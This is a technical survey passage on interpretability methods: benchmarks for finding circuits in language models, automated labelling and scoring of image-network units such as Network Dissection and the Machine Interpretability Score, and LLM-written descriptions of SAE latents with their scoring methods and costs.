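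They also trained a network to contain a known IOI circuit, to check directly whether each method found the right connections. The table gives some of their results. Lower is better in every column except the last, which gives the AUROC for the planted circuit.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
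| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Exact patching did worse than its approximations in two of these columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, and the effect of disabling connections one at a time may not predict the effect of disabling many together. Even the best methods had an AUROC of only about 0.8 for the planted circuit, so a method can score almost perfectly on faithfulness in one model and still misidentify some connections in another.

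Later methods improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. This gave scores of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09. *MechRL* (2026) trained one search program on twelve behaviours and used it to find circuits for new behaviours without a new search for each.

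### How much the settings decide

Changing the output measure or the way of disabling connections can produce a different circuit. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own measure, ACDC's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 on IOI and from 0.85 to 0.46 on the task about years. Setting disabled connections to zero, instead of using values from the contrasting prompt, lowered the IOI score to 0.54. But it raised the scores on two tiny networks with known circuits from 0.68 and 0.20 to a perfect 1.0.

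Mueller and colleagues reply that the contrasting prompt helps define what a circuit must explain. If it replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the circuit only has to explain why the model ranks the right name above a random one, which is easier than explaining how it chooses between the two people in the sentence. Their benchmark fixes the pairs of prompts so that all methods are tested on the same task, and it scores circuits of many sizes to avoid choosing a threshold. Investigators can also run several methods and see which connections recur. Libraries like *CircuitKIT* (2026), which contains thirteen search algorithms, make this easier.

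Averaging over circuit sizes also involves choosing how to weight them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared two rankings of components in Qwen3. The first recovered the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovered nothing until the circuit reached about 1% of the network and then overshot the full model. Both of the benchmark's summary scores slightly favoured the second ranking. A score that gives more weight to small circuits favoured the first, by 0.76 to 0.59.

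### Backup components

Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because disabling it doesn't change the answer, and keeps the other, which is now essential. Which head ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy network, where a gradient-based method found neither head.

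In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads are backups that take over when the main name movers fail. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the two groups separately, the main name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, because patching the main heads activated their replacements. When they also held varying sets of later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the effect rose to 1.16 for the main name movers and fell to 0.60 for the backups.

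Their search method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Across 15 combinations of model and task, with one configuration for each model, it averaged 0.65 on a scale where 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. Exact patching of one head at a time was almost as accurate, averaging 0.64, but it took 97 minutes on the largest model, compared with 14 to 16 for JuntaLearner. The best version of attribution patching averaged 0.56. Holding every eligible later component fixed during training made the results worse on two of the three models, so there is no general method for dealing with backups yet.

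### Several circuits for one behaviour

The two small circuits for Python documentation fit the model about equally well, but the one found by hand includes a head that ACDC's leaves out. Circuits can differ more when investigators ask different questions. One circuit may be enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it may change little because backups take over. An investigator looking for the heads whose removal stops the behaviour may therefore find a different set.

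Vaidyanathan and colleagues found signs of this when they compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution, a method trained to find heads that preserve the behaviour by themselves. Matryoshka Attribution did better at preserving the behaviour in 8 of the 15 combinations, but JuntaLearner did better at stopping it in 12.

Removing some circuits also stops the behaviour only because they contain heads that the model uses for everything. In Qwen3, one gradient-based method chose heads whose removal badly damaged performance on four of five tasks. On three of the five, however, removing them damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and specific to the task. These tests can rule out some candidates, but several may still pass.

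A good fit can even be an artefact of the search. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a network's weights so it could no longer perform a task, then searched it for circuits that reproduced the original network's predictions. All the methods did worse than on the trained network, but two alternatives to ACDC still partly succeeded, especially when they replaced activations with zeros. Running the same search on a shuffled network therefore shows how much of a circuit's fit could have come from the search alone.

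### Naming the parts

A finished search produces a list of connections, such as "head 9.7 to output", with no description of what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that programs increasingly find the components, but people still do most of the explaining.

One study used ACDC to find how GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she" after a name. The graph showed an unexpected route through the word "is". To interpret this route, the researchers had to check which words each head attended to on ordinary inputs and run further patching experiments on the intermediate steps. Choosing nodes that are too coarse can also hide a function. In the documentation model, one head does two different jobs at different positions in the text, but ACDC treated the head as a single node and could not separate them.

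Attribution graphs have the same problem, since each latent needs a label. Language models can describe individual latents, but someone still has to group related latents and work out what the whole chain computes. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a method aimed at automating this work. The evidence for it so far comes from short factual prompts in one small model, and it does not yet explain how attention moves information between words.

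## Labelling and scoring the units of image models

Explaining a circuit requires knowing what its parts respond to. Researchers have used programs to find this out for the channels of image networks since at least 2017, when Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection. This method compares where a channel is active with where a known concept appears.

### Matching a channel to a concept

Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "dog" or "grass". The program runs the network on every image and sets a threshold for each channel, which the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The pixels above the threshold are the channel's active region. The program then computes how well this region overlaps with each concept, a measure known as intersection over union:

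$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the active region of channel $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region marked as concept $c$. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The channel gets the label with the highest overlap, if that overlap is above a set minimum.

Suppose a channel's active region covers 100 pixels across all the images, while people have marked 150 pixels as "dog" and 1,000 as "grass". If 40 of the active pixels are on dogs, the overlap with "dog" is 40/(100 + 150 − 40), or 0.19. If the other 60 are on grass, the overlap with "grass" is 60/(100 + 1,000 − 60), or 0.06. The program chooses "dog", even though more of the active pixels are on grass, because the channel is inactive on nearly all the grass in the collection.

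Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the channels that matched a concept. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that this count depends on Broden's set of labelled concepts. The count leaves out a channel that responds to anything else, even if a person could easily recognise the pattern.

Later methods don't need marked pixels. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which can score how well any phrase fits any image. CLIP-Dissect then picks the phrase whose scores best match the channel's activations. MILAN writes a short description of the images that activate the channel most. Crowdworkers have since compared the labels from such methods. AI agents such as MAIA can also choose their own test images.

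### How much the strongest images leave out

CLIP-Dissect typically bases its label on the 100 images that activate a channel most, and MILAN uses only 15. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's influence such small sets cover. They set the channels of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to zero one at a time. For each of 50,000 photographs, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (the error that training minimises). They then worked out what share of the total change came from the photographs that activated the channel most:

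| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

The two columns would be the same if every photograph mattered equally. The strongest photographs matter more than average, but they are so few that a label based on 100 photographs covers inputs responsible for only 1.5% of what the channel does.

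The weaker activations can also have a different subject. One channel near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

The probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$, $P(c_i \mid x)$, comes either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. If the weights were 2 for "snow" and 1 for "dog", the predicted activation would be 2 for an image that certainly shows only snow and 1 for an image that certainly shows only a dog. To find the actual weights, the program fits a regression that sets most of them to zero. It then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would barely improve the prediction.

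They tested each description by using it to predict the channel's activations on new images. A different SigLIP model made the predictions, because a single model used for both jobs could misunderstand a concept in the same way twice and still get a high score. One of their two measures replaces the channel's real activations with the predicted ones:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in loss with predicted activations}}{\text{change in loss with the channel's average activation}}$$

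If using the average everywhere changes the loss by 10 units in total and using the predictions changes it by 8, the description scores 0.2. Labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect did poorly on this test, and the weighted sums scored more than three times as high.

Descriptions of SAE latents in image models still leave a lot unexplained. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) correlated predicted activations with real ones for basic SAEs trained on several image models. The average correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 across eight combinations of model and dataset. Even at 0.35, the predictions account for only about 12% of the variation in a latent's activity.

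### A test that needs no label

People can sometimes predict which images will activate a unit even if nobody has a good word for what it responds to. The forced-choice task that Borowski and colleagues used to compare natural photographs with synthetic images measures this predictability directly. In the usual form of the task, participants see nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers.

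How the task is built affects what the score means. To build 20 trials for a unit, the investigator takes the 200 images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. In each group, the 180 most extreme images are used as references, nine per trial, and the other 20 are used as the new images. Those 400 images make up about 0.03% of the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million photographs.

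Zimmermann and colleagues published the human scores from their 2023 comparison of nine models so that others could build a program to predict them. They tried two simple predictors: whether the unit's activation had a clear peak in one part of the image, and how rarely the unit was active. Neither was meaningfully related to the human scores, so a useful program would probably have to analyse the images too.

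### Giving the task to a similarity model

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced human participants with LPIPS, a model that measures how similar two images look. Its choices matched people's fairly well for the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but less well for later layers.

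*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) developed this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). MIS uses a newer similarity model that Fu, Tamir and colleagues describe in *DreamSim*. DreamSim uses several vision models to turn each image into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the lists for two images align. Fu and colleagues tuned it on human judgements of which of two images looked more like a third.

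Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating references in a trial and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones. The similarity of a new image $q$ to either set is its average similarity to the $K = 9$ images in it:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

where $f$ is DreamSim's similarity for two images. For each of the new images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

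$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The program is right if $\Delta_+$ is larger than $\Delta_-$. To distinguish clear cases from close ones, the score uses a probability of being right instead of a simple yes or no:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}$$

The MIS is the average of $p$ over the unit's 20 trials. The constant $\alpha$ determines how sharply confidence changes with the difference in similarity.

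Suppose the strongly activating new image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other new image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.5. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3, $\Delta_-$ is −0.15, and the difference between them is 0.45.

The published value of $\alpha$ is 0.16, which would give a probability of only 0.52 for this fairly clear case. But that value can't have produced the published scores if it multiplies the difference, as it does in the formula. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so they lie between −1 and 1, and the difference can't exceed 4. The highest possible score would be about 0.65, yet the paper reports groups of units that average 0.99.

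Dividing by 0.16 instead gives 0.94 for the example, and a difference of about 0.74 would give a score of 0.99. Division therefore fits the published results, but neither the paper nor its appendix confirms that it was used. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), has the same formula and value. Anyone reimplementing the score should check its range against the published results before comparing it with human accuracy.

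### Agreement with people

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel first compared the MIS with the human scores from 2023. They had used 5% of the scored units to choose $\alpha$, but had otherwise not fitted the program to these data. They also repeated the comparison with two older similarity models in place of DreamSim:

| Similarity model | Correlation with people, across models | Correlation with people, across units |
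|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The correlation across models is less impressive than it looks, because it is calculated from only 14 averages (the 2023 study tested nine models, two of them in several settings) and all three similarity models did about equally well on it. The correlation across individual units is more informative because it distinguishes the good similarity model from the mediocre ones.

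A correlation of 0.80 is also close to the highest that these data allow. Each unit's human score is an average of about 30 right-or-wrong answers. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, chance will typically move the measured figure by about 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated this noise and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82. Showing that another program predicts human scores better than the MIS would therefore probably require more human answers as well as a better program.

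To test the score's predictions, the researchers next computed the MIS for all the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested on people, and selected the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. The researchers then gave the forced-choice task to 236 people. Accuracy was close to the predicted values. It was highest on the high-scoring units, lower on units that the 2023 study had chosen at random, and lowest on the low-scoring units.

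Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 for the new data. Choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this result doesn't mean that the program did better than before. The test is valuable mainly because the program identified hard and easy units before any person had seen them.

### Scoring 70 million units

The 2023 study cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units. With the MIS, the researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Most of the work is running each network once over the photographs to find the extreme ones, which took less than an hour per model on average on a single graphics processor.

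The models' average scores were all between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. The best units in different models scored about equally well, so most of the difference in averages came from the worst units. In the models whose units varied most, the scores formed two clusters, one only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. A model's average can therefore depend more on how many unintelligible units it has than on how clear its typical unit is.

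More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. But high accuracy evidently doesn't require a much lower score, since the trade-off is milder among the highest-scoring models at each level of accuracy. GoogLeNet classified 69.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly and scored 0.908. One version of ResNet-50 classified 81.2% correctly and scored 0.901, and a newer model classified 88.1% correctly and scored 0.864.

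The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Their example images for units whose scores fell are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

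Units in wider layers scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, since a layer with more channels can represent more features without packing several into one channel. When the researchers averaged layers into five groups, the correlation between width and score was 0.94 for the most common layer types. Across individual layers it was only 0.26, so width is a weak predictor of any particular layer's score. The correlation between depth and score also fell, from 0.85 across groups to about 0.4 across individual layers.

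SAEs did not always help. In one GoogLeNet layer, whose channels already averaged 0.912, SAE latents scored about the same as the channels. In a ResNet-50 layer whose channels averaged 0.854, latents from an SAE with ten times as many entries averaged up to 0.922. The benefit of an SAE may therefore depend on how intelligible the original units are.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, later applied the score beyond image models, to three language models and to neurons recorded in the visual cortex of macaques. For the language models, they replaced photographs with single words and DreamSim with word representations from GPT-2 small. They chose these representations to avoid scoring a model by its own measure of similarity, but GPT-2 small was one of the three models, so the problem may remain for that model.

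### Right answers by elimination

A participant can do the forced-choice task without understanding what activates the unit. If all the weak references show maize, for example, and one of the new images does too, the other must be the right answer. The same shortcut is available to the program, as rearranging the formula makes clear:

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \left[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\right] + \left[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\right]$$

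The first bracket compares the new images with the strong references, and the second compares them with the weak ones. In the worked example, the brackets are 0.25 and 0.20. If the strong references had carried no information, the difference would still have been 0.20, and dividing it by 0.16 would have given a probability of 0.78.

Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination helps people. They replaced the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to interpret in the 2023 study, at 83% against 80%. The order reverses when those scores are compared with the new baselines, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and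 ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own.

They did not run this control on the MIS, so nobody knows how much elimination affects its ranking of the 835 models. The program could repeat the control with little computation by replacing the strong references in the same way and subtracting each model's result from its MIS. Until someone does that, small differences in MIS are weak evidence about which model people would understand better.

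In Colin and colleagues' own alternative to choosing between two images, participants study the images that most strongly activate a feature, with heat maps of where it is active, and then click where they expect it in a new image. The score depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all the points in the image. A click on a point with average activation counts as chance and scores 0.5. If the average ranks above 70% of the points and the click above 85%, the click is halfway between chance and the best possible result, and scores 0.75.

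In six vision transformers, the median score ranged from 71 to 86 out of 100. The four large general-purpose models, including CLIP, scored lower than a network of the same size trained only to classify labelled images. Scores did not correlate with performance on any of the benchmarks examined, which conflicts with the MIS result. However, six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the study tested SAE latents from one layer per model instead of all the units. Models whose features were active in a small area scored higher, although in 2023 a similar property did not predict the scores of individual units.

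People's confidence in describing features was a poor guide to how well people could locate them. When Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe the features in words, average confidence was highest for DINOv2, the model whose features people were worst at locating.

### High scores for networks that have learned little

The ResNet-50 that rose to 0.93 already scored well above 0.5 before any training. Units with random weights can respond to simple properties such as colour, and images with similar colours look alike to people and score as similar on DreamSim. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful baseline, as it is for relevance maps and probing classifiers.

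Damaged networks can score well too. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed various proportions of GoogLeNet's parameters. Some of the resulting networks still had high scores even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Across all the networks, the correlation between the score and the share of parameters removed was only 0.092.

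Network Dissection gave a different result when Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied it to versions of ResNet-50 with parameters removed. Interpretability held up until accuracy began to fall. The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different networks. Their measures also differ. A channel that responds to a shade of blue can get a high MIS even in a network that can't classify anything, while Network Dissection counts a channel as interpretable only if its activity matches a concept that people have marked.

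von Rad and Seuffert also found that units in the output layer, one for each class, consistently had low scores. This is surprising, because the strongest images for the "teapot" unit should mostly be teapots, which a person would notice at once. One possible reason is that photographs of the same kind of object can look quite different, and a model of visual similarity may miss what they have in common. In three of the networks, the score had almost no correlation with how accurately a unit recognised its class. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers of every model, so their main results don't cover this case.

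Other automated scores compare the meaning of the images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example images into representations of their content. It then measures how clear their common theme is and, separately, whether they contain several distinct themes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score that is high when a unit responds to similar images. Units that scored 0.9 responded to a single subject, such as close-up pictures of koalas. The researchers checked this score against the judgements of 71 people, who answered 1,000 questions about which set of images looked more alike.

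### What the similarity model brings with it

All of these scores depend on which images the program uses. The MIS normally uses only images from the two extremes, where people do best. Oikarinen and Weng's results suggest that the 200 strongest images account for well under 1% of a typical unit's effect on the output. The snow-and-dogs channel could therefore get a high score for its snow pictures even if the test included no dogs. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test on all 835 models, drawing the new images from less extreme parts of the range.

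The agreement with people arises partly because Fu and colleagues tuned DreamSim to human judgements of similarity. This makes DreamSim a good substitute for a participant, but also likely to miss what people miss. If a unit responds to a fine texture that neither people nor DreamSim pick up, its images will seem unrelated and its score will be low, even if the network uses the texture reliably.

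Developers could also train networks to score well, which Zimmermann and colleagues mention as both an opportunity and a risk. Such training might produce units whose extreme images look alike while the network's decisions are no easier to understand. They warn that people could then mistake a high score for a reason to trust the model.

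## Describing language-model features and scoring the descriptions

The Machine Interpretability Score can show that an image channel is predictable without anyone describing what it responds to. For language models, researchers usually want a description too, so they have one model write a description of each unit and another model test it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL.

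According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test excerpts.

More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly, partly because many neurons are polysemantic. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe, the descriptions of those directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Researchers now mostly apply the procedure to SAE latents.

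### From text to description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the pipeline:

1. Run the model on a large text sample and record where each latent is active. They used 10 million tokens, in chunks of 256.
2. Choose examples for each latent. They used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.
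3. Have the explainer write a short description of what the examples have in common.
4. Have the scorer use the description to make predictions about other excerpts, some of which activate the latent and some of which don't.

The text sample determines which latents the explainer can describe. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated on this sample. That fell to 5% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, as in the SAE's training, and to 1% with text closer to the training data. Short excerpts also limit the explainer, because a latent that depends on something several paragraphs earlier will be hard to interpret from 32 tokens.

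### Scoring by simulation

Bills and colleagues' method is called simulation scoring. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. These are the scores for three possible simulations:

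| Simulated activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 8 | 0.79 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |

The first simulation misses the weaker activation but scores highest. The second identifies exactly the right tokens but scores lower because it predicts equal activations for them. The third gets no credit for the last token because the true activation there equals the average of 2. Simulation scoring therefore mostly tests whether a description predicts the strongest activations.

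Scores also depend on the test text. Most units activate so rarely that random text contains few activations, so researchers usually combine the most strongly activating excerpts with some random ones. This mix makes overly broad descriptions hard to detect. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gave the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "stop", the simulator will mark every "stop", but nearly all of those in the test will follow "don't" or "won't", so the marks will be correct.

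Correlation also treats an error the same way whether or not it affects the model's output. In a stricter test, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed, much as Oikarinen and Weng later did for image channels. This test required a lot of computation, and Atkinson and Feucht report that correlation was a reasonable substitute.

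### Scoring a description as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should work as a classifier, separating text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. A description can wrongly include text that doesn't activate the latent, which lowers its precision, or miss text that does, which lowers its recall. Suppose a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and a text sample contains "stop" 100 times, 20 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers all 30 activations, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 30% because it also covers the other 70 occurrences. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 67%, because it misses the 10 activations after "won't".

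Detection is the simplest score that Paulo and colleagues use. The scorer reads the description and several excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the latent. It doesn't have to find the active token, so a description can score well by identifying the right kind of text. Detection can also fail to penalise descriptions that are too broad. For example, if a latent activates on only some uses of "stop", a description that covers every use can still score well, because the non-activating excerpts are random and rarely contain the word. A harder test would use excerpts that activate a similar latent. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which many descriptions could not distinguish a latent from its closest neighbours.

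Fuzzing tests a description against individual tokens. Each excerpt has some tokens marked, either the ones that activated the latent or others chosen at random, and the scorer decides whether the marks fit the description. Fuzzing can miss errors about context. One description referred to verbs that link a subject to further information, such as "is". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise the marked verbs. On detection, where guessing gives 0.5, it scored only 0.43 because such verbs occur in all kinds of text.

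Random marks can also make fuzzing too easy. A description of web links scored 0.97 on fuzzing, since random marks rarely fall on a link. Its simulation score was only 0.19 because the simulator couldn't predict which part of the link was active. But in EleutherAI's earlier tests, scorers usually failed to identify wrongly marked excerpts, so the difficulty seems to depend heavily on the scorer and the set-up.

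Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict the excerpt. The value of a description $z$ for an excerpt $x$ is

$$v = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is a filler description, "Various unrelated sentences". If a description of football positions makes a sentence about a tight end 20 times more probable, $v$ is about 3. If it makes a recipe half as probable, $v$ is about −0.7. The score is the AUROC when $v$ is used to separate activating excerpts from the rest. A good description can score badly if the scorer doesn't adjust its predictions to it, and Paulo and colleagues think their current set-up could be improved.

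Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the description and the excerpts into lists of numbers, then checks whether activating excerpts are closer to the description than non-activating ones. Because it compares overall meaning, it can give low scores to correct descriptions of latents that activate on small grammatical words. For example, a description of logical connectives correctly predicted that a latent would activate on "plus" and had a simulation score of 0.73, but its embedding score was 0.43. Another description, which mentioned movement, had an embedding score of 0.74 because most of the activating excerpts involved motion, but its simulation score was 0.04 because the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

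Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.15 for surprisal. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores, because disagreements between them help show what is wrong with a description. For example, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the description has the right tokens but the wrong context.

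Another approach, which EleutherAI calls generation scoring, has a language model write new texts from the description and checks whether they activate the latent. Many descriptions failed this test. A description that is too narrow can still pass. For example, a model given the description "'stop' after 'don't'" would write only sentences that activate the latent, even if the latent also activates on "stop" in other contexts. Intruder detection, the method in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, needs no description.

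### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each:

| Method | With Llama 70B | With Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost only about $50, using a small specialised model. They don't give figures for surprisal or intervention scoring.

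The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models don't provide these, so anyone using such a model would have to pay for the more expensive form. Llama 70B, the cheaper scorer, is often good enough for detection and fuzzing, where it and Claude gave similar scores to the same descriptions. Claude was better at simulation, which is a harder task.

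Writing the descriptions costs an estimated $200 per million latents, much less than scoring them. Model prices change quickly, so the cost ratios between methods are more useful than the dollar amounts. An investigator could use embedding scores to discard poor descriptions, then spend more to score the rest with detection and fuzzing.

### Which examples the explainer sees

An explainer given only a latent's strongest examples tends to write a narrow description. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest examples were about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. The explainer's description of that concept scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the latent's whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description based on the whole range was broader and scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

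Sampling from the whole range can also hide a pattern. Another latent's strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the resulting description scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given random examples, the explainer produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and words signalling possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing.

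Descriptions written from a broader sample had slightly better fuzzing scores, with a median of 0.77 for examples taken evenly from across the activation range and 0.76 for random examples, compared with 0.73 for the strongest ones. Embedding scores were higher for the strongest examples, at 0.70 compared with 0.66 for random ones. These average differences are small, but the differences for individual latents are large, so it makes sense to write a description from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores better. The test excerpts must then cover the whole range, because a test on only the strongest examples would favour narrow descriptions.

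Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but 60 examples did no better. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

Another way to cover several patterns is to group the examples, so that the explainer doesn't have to look for one pattern that fits them all. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied this to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Each expert handles many unrelated kinds of text. In one model, descriptions based on common word pairs had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59, while descriptions based on whole passages were broader, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81. When the researchers grouped the passages by SAE latent, and included passages where the latent was active but the model did not choose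 the expert, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64.

### Features described by their effects

Some latents have no obvious pattern in the text that activates them but a clear effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. EleutherAI found one that was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation marks and most strongly promoted the words "her", "she" and "herself". This effect can be described in a few words, but a description of the latent's inputs would have to explain how the model predicts that a feminine pronoun is coming.

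Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to collect evidence about effects. One, VocabProj, uses the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token. Applying it to the latent's direction $v$ gives

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The explainer sees the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method, TokenChange, sets the latent to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. VocabProj is cheaper, but it ignores how later layers respond to the latent, so only TokenChange measures an actual effect.

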